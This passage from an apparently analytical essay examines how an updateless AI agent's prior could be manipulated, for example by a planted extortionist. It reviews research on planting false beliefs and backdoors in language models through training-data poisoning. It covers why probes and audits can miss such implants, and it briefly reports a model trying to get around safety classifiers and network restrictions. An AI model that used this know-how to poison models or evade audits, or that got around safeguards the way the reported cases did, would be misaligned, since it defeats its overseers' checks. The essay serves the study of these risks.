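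Punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, which is a good reason to give unconditional threateners a low weight in the prior, and may well keep their share below 1 in 100. It is harder to justify a share below 1 in 10,000 on this basis, or to rule out a single planted being with a narrow demand. This reasoning also doesn't stop a manipulator from writing in a weight they don't believe.

### Who would plant one

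A merely possible extortionist cannot bribe an engineer or interfere with training. If someone deliberately planted it in the prior, that someone is a real person or organisation that expects to gain something in the real world.

One party that might plant the extortionist is a real strategic threatener that wants to profit from an agent that would otherwise refuse. A larger planted weight also lets it demand more. With s at 0.05 and h at 1,000, an agent that must either always refuse or always comply will accept any demand below about 20 units if q is 0.001, and below about 167 if q is 0.01, assuming the real and planted threateners make the same demand.

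Someone who wants the service itself might also plant an extortionist. The music-loving sponsor who bribed the engineer, for example, could have used a threat instead of a trade by planting a being that will destroy something the client values in the being's own world unless the agent makes music in this one. A rival who only wants to damage the developer could choose any demand that uses up a lot of resources. In both cases, the developer gives up resources to avoid a punishment that nobody in the actual world would have carried out.

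A real adversary would often have an easier way to get the same result. The experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) prompt agents built on large language models to ignore empty threats, such as a protester's vow to stop watering their own houseplants, and always to give in to highly effective ones. An adversary who controls an agent's instructions or training could write a similar rule in its own favour. The agent wouldn't need to be updateless, and the adversary could test the rule without calculating how thousands of possible worlds weigh against each other.

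Planting an extortionist has a clear advantage over training the behaviour directly when the agent can inspect and repair itself. Such an agent might treat a trained habit of obeying strangers as a fault, because the habit conflicts with its goals, but it has no such reason to remove a policy that follows from its own goals and prior. Planting an extortionist also suits an adversary who can influence an agent's beliefs, for instance by adding text to its training data, but not its rewards. An adversary with full access to the training process and no concern about self-repair would probably train the behaviour directly.

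## Shaping and inspecting the prior of a trained system

Adding text to an AI's training data plants an extortionist in its prior only if training turns the text into something that works like a prior. The agents described so far have an explicit prior, with a number for each possible world, so a manipulator only has to change the numbers. Today's large language models are neural networks with billions of parameters, and no single parameter gives the probability of Lizard World. If such a model has a prior at all, it is a pattern in how the model behaves across many situations, which is harder to set precisely and harder to check.

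### What could count as a network's prior

The nearest counterpart to a prior in a trained network is what the model has learned by the end of training, before it reads its first prompt. The network's initial parameters are random numbers, which would be a poor basis for an agent's plans. On this reading, a prompt is an observation, so anyone who shapes the training data helps to set the prior, while someone who only writes prompts supplies evidence.

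The pattern also has to be consistent enough to count as a set of probabilities. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes a test called ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions fit together. For instance, one copy of a model states the probability of A, another copy states the probability of A and B, and the second figure should not exceed the first. In August 2026 the best models were still well short of full consistency. Knowing decision theory does not seem to be enough, since Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on a separate test of decision-theoretic reasoning.

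Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% that some being exists, and 3% that the being exists and punishes refusal. No prior fits both answers. If the punishment would lower utility by 1,000 and the service the being demands would lower it by 25 nearly everywhere, the first answer puts the expected punishment at 20 or less, so the model should refuse. The second puts it at 30, so the model should comply. A manipulator who hopes to reverse such a model's policy by moving the odds from 1:200 to 1:50 can't rely on its probabilities being that precise, and neither can an auditor.

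### Planting beliefs by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply language models hold false facts planted in them. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They tried three ways of planting a fact: stating it in a persuasive system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), editing the model's parameters directly, and *synthetic document finetuning*. In the last method, the model trains further on 40,000 generated documents that take the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

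The 24 false facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers tested whether a model would use a planted fact without a reminder by giving it tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models generally acted on the planted facts, except for the most absurd ones. Models with edited parameters mostly did not.

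Prompting and document training produced different results when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it and defended it. In a test of six planted facts on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, no method of making it reason longer consistently weakened its belief.

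Absurd facts were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looked for a method between prompting and document training. It trained a model on documents that each came with a list of the facts they assumed, so that listing a fact in a later prompt would make the model believe it. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the belief when someone pushed back over several turns. Beliefs from document training held up better.

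These results bear on choosing an updateless prior because they show that someone can set some of a model's starting beliefs through text alone, and that the beliefs can survive argument. But a model can hold a belief against argument without being updateless. A model that insists on 450°F rejects the evidence against it, whereas an updateless agent in the counterfactual mugging accepts that the coin landed tails and pays anyway. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to prove to the model that some world is not actual, confirm that it accepts the proof, and then test whether that world still affects its choices. Slocum and colleagues tested only whether models believed the facts.

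The experiments also planted a different kind of content, facts about the actual world that the model was meant to believe. A manipulator of an updateless agent might instead want to raise a world's weight from 0.5% to 2%, or to give weight to a being that the agent will always know does not exist. Slocum and colleagues point out that they studied isolated facts, and that larger belief systems or moral beliefs may behave differently. If Wei Dai is right that a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, planting a prior means planting values, which these experiments did not attempt.

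One of their findings could still help a manipulator. Planted facts held up best when they contradicted little of the model's existing knowledge. A claim about a world that nobody can observe contradicts none of it, so it might be easy to plant. But the model might equally treat the claim like the fiction in its training data.

An outsider would first need to get documents into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs hardly depends on model size. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would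 have made large models much harder to poison.

This makes it more plausible that an outsider could influence a large model's prior, but it is weaker evidence about what they could put there. The planted behaviour in the main experiment was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is more like a reflex than a belief. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant a single fact. An extortionist in the prior would have to influence the model's behaviour more than either, because the model would need to consider it in every relevant decision. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a second planted behaviour, a switch from English to German.

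### How models answer Newcomb-like problems

An extortionist planted in an agent's prior, however firmly, affects the agent only if its reasoning leads it to obey. Newcomb's problem is the usual test of how a model reasons about predictors. A reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. *Causal decision theory*, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change their contents. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw and recommends taking only the second box. An updateless agent also takes only the second box.

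In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem if they were better at decision theory and more capable in general. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal LessWrong post that reports this finding, tested seven models on the problem in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box.

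The post's author then asked whether the models would change their answer if the $1 million prize became $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the two choices are worth

- one box: 0.99 × 1,001 ≈ $991
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 ≈ $1,010.

DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated about the same two figures but still took one. At 99% accuracy, taking both boxes is now better under both the evidential and the updateless rule, and taking one is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. A model that still takes one box without assuming a predictor that accurate is following some other rule, and may just be repeating the answer it learned for the famous version.

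A much larger test is DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. 407 questions have correct answers, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the questions with correct answers, where guessing would earn 40%. On attitudes, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models leaned further towards evidential decision theory.

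Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten runs, and never at 100%.

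Kundu and colleagues explain the pattern with a number b, the probability that if one player changes its choice, the other will make the same change. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who starts from mutual defection expects 3b from switching to cooperation, so switching is better when b exceeds one third. This is ordinary game theory when b is 0, and the other player is in effect an exact copy when b is 1.

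The number b plays much the same role as r, the strength of the link between worlds in the threshold calculation. At least for these models, an assumed link with another agent is easy to manipulate. A single line in the prompt changed what most of the models did, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity.

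None of this shows that the models are updateless. An updateful agent that treats its choice as evidence will also take one box and cooperate with its copy. Emery Cooper, a DTBench researcher, reviewed the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory, excluding those that also tested something else. Of the remaining 17, Cooper counted only two on which the updateful and updateless versions of the theory give different answers.

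One question she left out is about an AI assistant that reviews a program for a user called Alice. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory more than evidential decision theory, and the model being tested must decide whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs. DTBench counts this as the causal answer, but a model could easily prefer evidential decision theory and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn Alice.

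A model may also act differently from what it recommends. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier informal survey, warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Pilot tests by the same author suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

The counterfactual mugging would be a more direct test, because the two kinds of agent respond to it differently. The experimenter would need to disguise it, since a model that has read LessWrong may recognise the story and give the forum's usual answer. Varying the odds and the sums would help, because an agent that calculates from its prior should stop paying when the prize falls below the threshold, while a model that has memorised the answer may keep paying.

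### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor who suspects somebody has slanted an agent's prior could look at the agent's code, training data, internal workings or choices.

If the code contains a short list of worlds with a probability beside each, the auditor can read the prior directly. A universal prior is harder to check, even with the full code, because the auditor has to search for the programs that produce a given world. An auditor who finds a 20-bit program for an extortionist's world knows that the world has a weight of at least 2^−20, about one in a million. But a shorter program may exist that the auditor has not found, and no general procedure can rule this out. A manipulator who designed the programming language to give that world a short code would already know the shorter program.

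For a trained model, the closest thing to reading the code is reading the training data, but the amount of data makes this difficult. The 250 malicious documents made up only 0.00016% of the text used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. Those documents contained gibberish, which would at least look odd to a reader. Text that plants an extortionist in the prior could be harder to spot, because it might look like a short story or a forum post about decision theory, and a large collection of web pages will contain many harmless examples of both.

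Knowing where each document came from may therefore be more useful than reading it, but outsiders seldom have this information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic's own assessment includes a review of training data, but a reader of this description could not trace a suspicious document to its supplier. The synthetic data add another step to trace, since the model that generated them also had a prior.

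Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from it. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. After document training, ordinary truth probes mostly labelled the planted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. The researchers also planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used a stricter kind of probe to search for any feature that separated the planted falsehoods from the truths. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

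An auditor would have a harder job than these researchers, who knew which facts they had planted. A more serious problem is that a truth probe measures the wrong thing. An updateless agent with an extortionist planted in its prior may correctly represent "this being exists" as false and still obey the being. The auditor would need a probe for how much weight the agent's decisions give to a world it knows isn't actual. Slocum and colleagues found features in one probe that responded to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may well mark hypotheticals internally, but marking a scenario as hypothetical is very different from giving it weight in decisions.

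An auditor can observe an agent's behaviour without interpreting its internal workings, but has to test the situations that trigger the behaviour in question. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted trigger-dependent behaviour in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The behaviour never appeared on prompts without the trigger, at any model size or later stage of training, and the models were as capable as clean ones. An extortionist that makes demands only in a narrow set of circumstances could be just as hard to detect.

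An audit can miss rare behaviour even when that behaviour needs no trigger. Anthropic's monitoring detected Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of completions, an auditor who samples 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of missing it.

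### Why choices cannot separate probability from value

Even if an auditor overcame all this and knew what an agent would choose in every possible situation, the agent's prior would still be uncertain, because choices depend on probability multiplied by value. For example, there could be three versions of the agent that manages a client's energy and can spend 100 units on music for a merely possible being. Agent B gives the music lover's world twice the odds that agent A does, but cares half as much about what happens there. Agent C gives it half of A's odds and cares twice as much as A.

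| Agent | Odds, music lover's world to client's | Value of each unit produced there | Expected gain from an offer of 4,000 | Expected gain from an offer of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 : 50 | 1 | 4,000 × 1 ÷ 50 = 80 | 6,000 × 1 ÷ 50 = 120 |
| B | 1 : 25 | 0.5 | 4,000 × 0.5 ÷ 25 = 80 | 6,000 × 0.5 ÷ 25 = 120 |
| C | 1 : 100 | 2 | 4,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 80 | 6,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 120 |

Making music costs 100, so all three refuse the smaller offer and accept the larger one. They will agree on every other offer too, because multiplying a world's probability by any number and dividing its utilities by the same number leaves the product in the updateless sum Σ P(w) × U(w, π) unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then multiplies every policy's total by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

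The standard way to test whether someone thinks rain is more likely than not is to let them choose between $10 if it rains and $10 if it doesn't. This assumes that $10 is worth the same to them in either case, which is usually reasonable. But an updateless agent may care more about one world than another, so the auditor has no prize whose value is known to be equal in both.

The auditor can predict which beings the agent will serve without separating its probabilities from its values, but the distinction matters when someone wants to know whether an engineer misstated the odds, or when the makers try to repair the agent. Suppose they cap the value each agent can place on anything in the music lover's world at 8,000, and the being offers 15,000 units. Agent A now expects to gain 8,000 ÷ 50 = 160 and B expects 7,500 ÷ 25 = 300, so both still make music. Agent C expects only 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80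 and stops, although all three behaved identically before the repair.

Asking the agent for its probabilities is unreliable. Besides the inconsistencies in ACCoRD, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A manipulator could also train a model to report an innocent prior.

The same difficulty arises when agents try to learn about each other. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, calls a model unidentifiable if no amount of data can distinguish it from competing models. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a pot and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder regards any share below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair share lowers its utility by F because of resentment, while rejecting one raises its utility by I because a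 reputation for toughness may bring better offers later. It accepts an unfair share only if the share exceeds F + I.

One hypothesis is that the responder mainly cares about fairness (F = 0.15, I = 0.05), and the other is that it mainly cares about reputation (F = 0.05, I = 0.15). Since F + I is 0.2 in both cases, the two hypotheses predict the same responses in every game the proposer has watched. The proposer's probabilities for the two hypotheses therefore stay where they started, no matter how many games it has watched.

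The two then play a final game, which both know will not be repeated, so reputation no longer matters. A responder that cares about fairness will accept anything above 0.15, and one that cares about reputation will accept anything above 0.05. Offering just over 0.15 leaves the proposer with about 0.85 for certain, while offering just over 0.05 leaves it with about 0.95, but only if the responder cares about reputation. If the proposer considers both types equally likely, the lower offer has an expected value of about 0.475, so it makes the higher one. If its prior instead assigns a probability of 0.9 to the responder caring about reputation, the lower offer has an expected value of about 0.855, slightly more than 0.85, so it makes the lower one. If the responder actually cares about fairness, it rejects that offer and both get nothing.

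Clifton's proposer is an ordinary updateful agent, but a manipulator who sets its prior at 0.9 can still cause a lasting mistake if the rival hypotheses predict the same observations. An auditor can have the same trouble telling hypotheses apart. An agent may refuse threats throughout testing because its prior contains few unconditional threateners, or because it expects further dealings with whoever is testing it. Both explanations can fit all the tests yet predict different behavior once the agent is deployed.

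Clifton adds that agents sometimes hide their private information, as when a responder rejects offers in order to seem tougher than it is. One remedy he proposes is specifying good priors at the outset. This may well help, but it depends on whoever specifies the priors.

### The cost of publishing a prior

A developer could make an audit easier by publishing the agent's prior, if the agent has an explicit one. Clients could then check the prior for slanted odds, and other developers could check that their agents would not misread it, but actual extortionists could read it too.

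In the earlier example with a punishment of 1,000, an agent gave in to demands below about 20 if the weight q on unconditional threateners was 0.001, and below about 167 if q was 0.01. Suppose an extortionist faces one of these agents and has committed to punishing refusal, which would lose it 50. If it knows the agent's prior, it demands 19 from the first agent or 166 from the second. If it doesn't, and thinks the two agents equally likely, it demands 166, because that gains it (166 − 50) ÷ 2 = 58 on average, while demanding 19 gains it only 19.

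| | Published prior | Secret prior |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with q = 0.001 | Pays 19 | Refuses and loses 1,000 |
| Agent with q = 0.01 | Pays 166 | Pays 166 |
| Extortionist's average gain | 92.5 | 58 |

Publication helps the extortionist, but in this example it helps the first agent far more, because it prevents a threat that would have failed and ended in punishment. Such a threat would rest on the same misjudgement that led to the worst outcome in Clifton's threat game. With some other numbers, secrecy is better. If the extortionist lost more than 128 by punishing, the higher demand would no longer be worth the risk, so it would demand 19 from everybody, and secrecy would save the second agent 147. Secrecy also helps the first agent if the extortionist is bluffing, because the agent refuses and loses nothing.

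An agent whose prior makes it refuse every threat benefits from having that prior published, because strategic threateners then leave it alone. But if the developers of such agents publish, those who would rather keep their agents' priors private have a problem, because an extortionist can infer that an agent with an unpublished prior probably gives in to some threats. A confidential audit, in which a trusted third party reads the prior and announces only whether it passed, doesn't fully solve this. If the audit tests for refusing threats, extortionists can use the results to target agents that haven't passed.

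Publishing a document in the actual world does not affect a merely possible extortionist, because it gives the extortionist no information. The agent's policy depends on how well, according to its prior, such an extortionist can predict the agent.

An adversary may not need a published prior if the system is a trained model. If the model responds to test demands as it would to real ones, anyone who can query it can present a demand of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and continue halving the range. Ten queries can locate a threshold between 0 and 1,000 to within one unit. A developer who wanted to keep the threshold secret would have to restrict who can query the model, or train it to recognise such probing, which would also make it harder to audit.

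## Restricting which priors are allowed

An auditor who can read an agent's prior still needs a standard to judge it by. Theorists have proposed several rules for what an updateless agent's prior may contain, or for how the agent may use it. Most of them were worried about agents that never learn or that coordinate badly, not about manipulation by bribed engineers, so this section's assessments of how well each rule would stop a manipulator are mostly inferences.

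### The makers' own prior

One speaker in the dialogue in Demski's essay on updatelessness proposes giving the agent exactly its makers' prior, not a broader or better-informed one. This rules out what the bribed engineer did. The client puts the odds of the music lover's world at 1 to 200, so the agent must use the same odds, and it spends its energy on the client.

The rule also stops developers from trying to bargain harder by giving an AI a prior they don't hold themselves. A developer that follows the rule is at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it, as was the firm that kept a manager with accurate beliefs while its rival hired one with mistaken beliefs.

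Demski replies that nobody knows their own prior well enough to write it down. When asked about the music lover, the client might say "somewhere between 1 to 50 and 1 to 200." The threshold of 1 to 100 is in that range, so whoever turns the answer into a number decides whether the agent makes music. The other speaker suggests that the AI could estimate the human prior by studying people, but this would require an updateless agent to learn which prior is right.

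It is also unclear which date the prior should come from. People's probabilities today reflect what they have observed. An agent that starts from them gives no weight to worlds its makers have ruled out, so beings in those worlds cannot influence it. But it will also refuse to pay Omega if its makers saw the coin land tails before they built it. To give the agent an earlier prior, somebody has to decide which of the makers' observations to leave out. Leaving out one observation that is four times as probable in the client's world as in the music lover's would move the odds from 1:200 to 1:50.

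### Limiting the links between worlds

Demski also considers limiting how much events in one world may depend on the agent's actions in another. For instance, the prior might rule out any being that responds to more than five of the agent's decisions in other worlds. In the endless mugging, the agent would then pay Omega $500 in total instead of $100 a week forever. The limit would also exclude Lizard World, where the reward depends on everything the agent does on Earth.

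A manipulator could get around this limit by putting twenty beings in the prior that each respond to a different set of five decisions. To prevent that, the limit would have to apply to all the beings combined.

The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that the links that the prior rules out may really exist, in which case the builders have made the agent delusional. Demski concedes that nothing in reality forbids the endless mugging or Lizard World. If Omega really would have made all its payments after heads, an agent that stops paying after five of a hundred visits gives up 95 × $4,950, or $470,250, in expected value at the time of the toss.

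He offers two partial defences. Learning theorists often assume that an environment contains no deadly traps, because otherwise it may not be rational to explore. A limit on links might be a similar simplification. An agent with finite computing power can also believe in only finitely many links at a time, so some limit might arise without anyone imposing it.

Limiting the strength of links instead of their number could do serious harm. Refusing threats works only through such a link, because what the agent would do if threatened affects whether anyone threatens it. In the earlier extortion example, refusing lost its advantage once strategic threateners misjudged a refuser 1% of the time. If the prior capped their reliability below 99% to protect the agent from imaginary lizards, the agent would therefore give in to real extortionists.

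### A standard universal prior

A regulator could instead require every developer to use the same universal prior. Engineers could then no longer set the odds by hand, or invent a programming language that gives a sponsor's favourite world a short code. But the regulator would have to choose the universal machine that defines the prior, and small differences between machines matter.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines multiplies any world's weight by at most 4^c. Even a one-bit difference is enough to matter for an updateless agent. If one world's program gets one bit shorter and another's gets one bit longer, the odds between them change by a factor of four, for example from 1:200 to 1:50.

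The regulator's task would be easier if one machine were the natural choice. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller looks for a way to tell natural machines from rigged ones. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses. On a sensible machine, the shortest program that prints the string is probably about a million bits long, so its weight is about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second machine that prints the string when its input is a single 0, and that passes the rest of the input to the sensible machine when the first bit is 1. This second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a weight of more than one half. A manipulator could give a whole world a high weight in the same way.

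Müller proposed that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the sensible one after reading a single 1, whereas the sensible machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads random bits, skipping any that would stop it from being universal. After each bit, the walk moves to the machine that the current one now imitates. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights. Rigged machines would get little weight because the walk would seldom reach them.

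He proved that no such shares exist. His proof constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which the walk moves from machine number i to the next with a probability of 1 − 2^−i. Starting from the first machine, the chance of following the sequence forever is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

With at least that probability, the walk never comes back to where it started.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but none of them is uniquely natural. Relabelling the outputs of all the machines in a set produces another set with equally good mathematical properties, and the two can give the same string different weights. Müller compares this to renaming the things that the strings describe. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, for example, someone must first encode its state as a string, and they could list either the particles' positions or their velocities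 first. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, but his theorems cover only his own construction.

Averaging over machines doesn't restrict the choice of prior either. Young shows that a weighted average over all universal machines yields the same class of priors as choosing one machine, so an engineer who sets the weights has as much freedom as one who picks the machine.

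The regulator could settle for a conventional choice of universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the specific machine matters little if everyone can agree on a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. A convention would stop an engineer from designing a machine for one sponsor. But each user in that scheme also adds background information, which can include a translator for their preferred language. Adding this information makes the standard machine equivalent to a different universal machine, so an engineer could put the rigged language in the background information.

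Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine may not exclude rigged machines either. Leike and Hutter calculated the translators' lengths for their dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect punishment if it departs from a chosen policy. For this to keep AIXI on the policy whenever it expects a value above 0.01 from following it, the rigged machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. To imitate the rigged machine, the reference machine needs roughly a description of itself, the policy and the number 0.01. If the policy is as simple as "always make music", that description may be short enough to meet the requirement.

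A more cautious approach is to use only conclusions that hold on every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* does for its predictions. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, every machine predicts another 1. But whether the music lover's odds are above 1 to 100 depends on the universal machine, so this approach cannot determine what an updateless agent should do.

No computer can apply a universal prior exactly, whichever machine the regulator picks. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. A real agent must therefore use an approximation, and someone has to decide which programs it leaves out.

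### A prior computed from shared data

Clifton proposes that developers whose agents will meet rely on data instead of a standard machine. The developers agree in advance on a loss function L, which scores how badly a probability fits a set of observations. When their agents meet, both use the probability p that minimises L(p, H), where H is the data both have seen.

In his threat example, p is the probability that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, and the target gives in if p exceeds 0.1. Suppose both sides have seen 40 earlier threateners, 2 of whom were committed. If L is the sum of the squared differences between p and each outcome, counting a committed threatener as 1 and any other as 0, it is lowest at p = 2/40 = 0.05. Since this is below 0.1, the target would refuse. The threatener knows this, so it makes no threat.

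Under this rule, the target's developer cannot lower p to discourage threats, and the threatener's developer cannot give its agent unshakeable confidence that targets will pay. The rule disadvantages a developer who could have avoided a threat by setting a lower p, and who now has to pay whenever the shared p is above 0.1.

Both agents would have a reason to lie under the simpler method of averaging the probabilities they report. Suppose each believes that p is 0.15. If both are honest, the average is 0.15 and the target pays. If the target reports 0, the average falls to 0.075 and the threatener makes no threat. A threatener who expects this will report 1, which raises the average to 0.5. Since the target always prefers a lower average and the threatener a higher one, they report 0 and 1 whatever the evidence. With shared data, neither can change the result by misreporting its beliefs.

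The developers can still influence the result through the loss function. When data are scarce, statisticians often add a term that pulls the estimate towards a default. If this term is equivalent to observing ten more threateners, five of them committed, the best fit becomes (2 + 5)/(40 + 10) = 0.14 and the target pays. Developers would therefore bargain over the default much as they would over a prior. There are no observations of a merely possible being, so the default alone determines the estimate.

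A commenter objected that developers who could coordinate this closely might as well deploy a single agent. Clifton thinks a narrower agreement, covering only certain high-stakes encounters, may be more realistic. He leaves open how the agents would decide when it applies.

### Choosing by the worst case

Instead of restricting the prior, a developer can give the agent a set of priors and have it judge each policy by the prior under which that policy does worst. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst case. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, develops this kind of reasoning much further. Kosoy explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that they designed it for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, and for environments that can simulate what an agent will do.

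The rule still lets an agent benefit from the ordinary counterfactual mugging. If every prior in the set gives heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of at least 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940, so the agent pays.

Suppose the client contributes a prior with odds of 1:200 for the music lover's world, and the bribed engineer adds one with odds of 1:50. The being might offer to produce 10,000 units of what the client wants if the agent makes music, or threaten to destroy 10,000 units if it doesn't. In either case, making music would leave the client with 100 fewer units.

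| Situation | Policy | Expected value at 1:200 | Expected value at 1:50 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Make music | −49.8 | +98.0 | −49.8 |
| Offer | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | Make music | −99.5 | −98.0 | −99.5 |
| Threat | Refuse | −49.8 | −196.1 | −196.1 |

The agent refuses the offer. The engineer would have to remove every prior with odds below 1:100 to change this, so the client's honest prior protects the agent. But the agent gives in to the threat if even one prior is planted, however many honest ones the set contains. An updateless agent with a single prior would treat the offer and the threat alike, because the difference between making music and refusing is the same in both. A manipulator who knows that the agent uses the worst-case rule will therefore plant a threat.

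A related rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best one available under each prior and picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. In both situations, making music falls short by at most 49.8 and refusing by at most 98.0, so the agent makes music each time. What happens to the offer therefore depends on which of the two rules the agent uses.

The developer also has to limit the set of priors. Suppose the set contained every universal prior. Then for any policy, it would include a prior, like those of Leike and Hutter, that puts nearly all its weight on a world where the policy's first action leads to zero reward forever. Every policy would have practically the same worst case, so the rule could not choose between them.

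### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski also suggests treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. In his example, the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times, always using the same coin toss. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars if the coin landed tails. If the coin landed heads, it ends up with 500 + 10,000k. Nash's formula for a fair division, with both sides getting nothing if they fail to agree, selects the k that maximises

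(500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k).

| Payments (k) | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times, because each payment adds $4,950 to its expected value. Bargaining keeps the agent from losing everything it has in the tails world for the sake of the heads world, but it also makes the agent refuse three payments that were worth making by its own probabilities.

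In the follow-up *Geometric UDT*, Demski notes that a bargaining agent acts as if maximising expected value under a different prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and calls the agent's actual probabilities the "honest" prior. In the example, two payments maximise expected value only if the odds of heads are 1 to 100, even though the agent believes heads and tails are equally likely.

The formula in the example ignores the probability of each hypothesis, so a manipulator gains nothing by changing the odds. But its result depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If the designer splits heads into two hypotheses that agree about the money, the heads factor enters the product twice and the agent pays three times. *Geometric UDT* suggests reducing this problem by weighting each hypothesis by its probability, but then the odds matter again, and raising the probability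 of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the number of payments from two to four.

The result also depends on the fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. *Geometric UDT* uses the policy of an updateful agent as the fallback, so no hypothesis does worse than it would with such an agent. This strongly protects against planted beings. The music lover cannot take 100 units from the client's world without giving something back there, and it has no way to do so. The same is true of an extortionist in another world.

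The same protection also blocks exchanges that an updateless agent is supposed to make. An updateful agent never pays Omega after tails, so the fallback in the tails world is a guaranteed $500, and any payment would leave less than that. With this fallback, the agent in the five-visit example pays nothing. With a fallback of $200 for both heads and tails, it pays once. A designer can therefore choose whether the agent makes zero, one or two payments without changing any probabilities.

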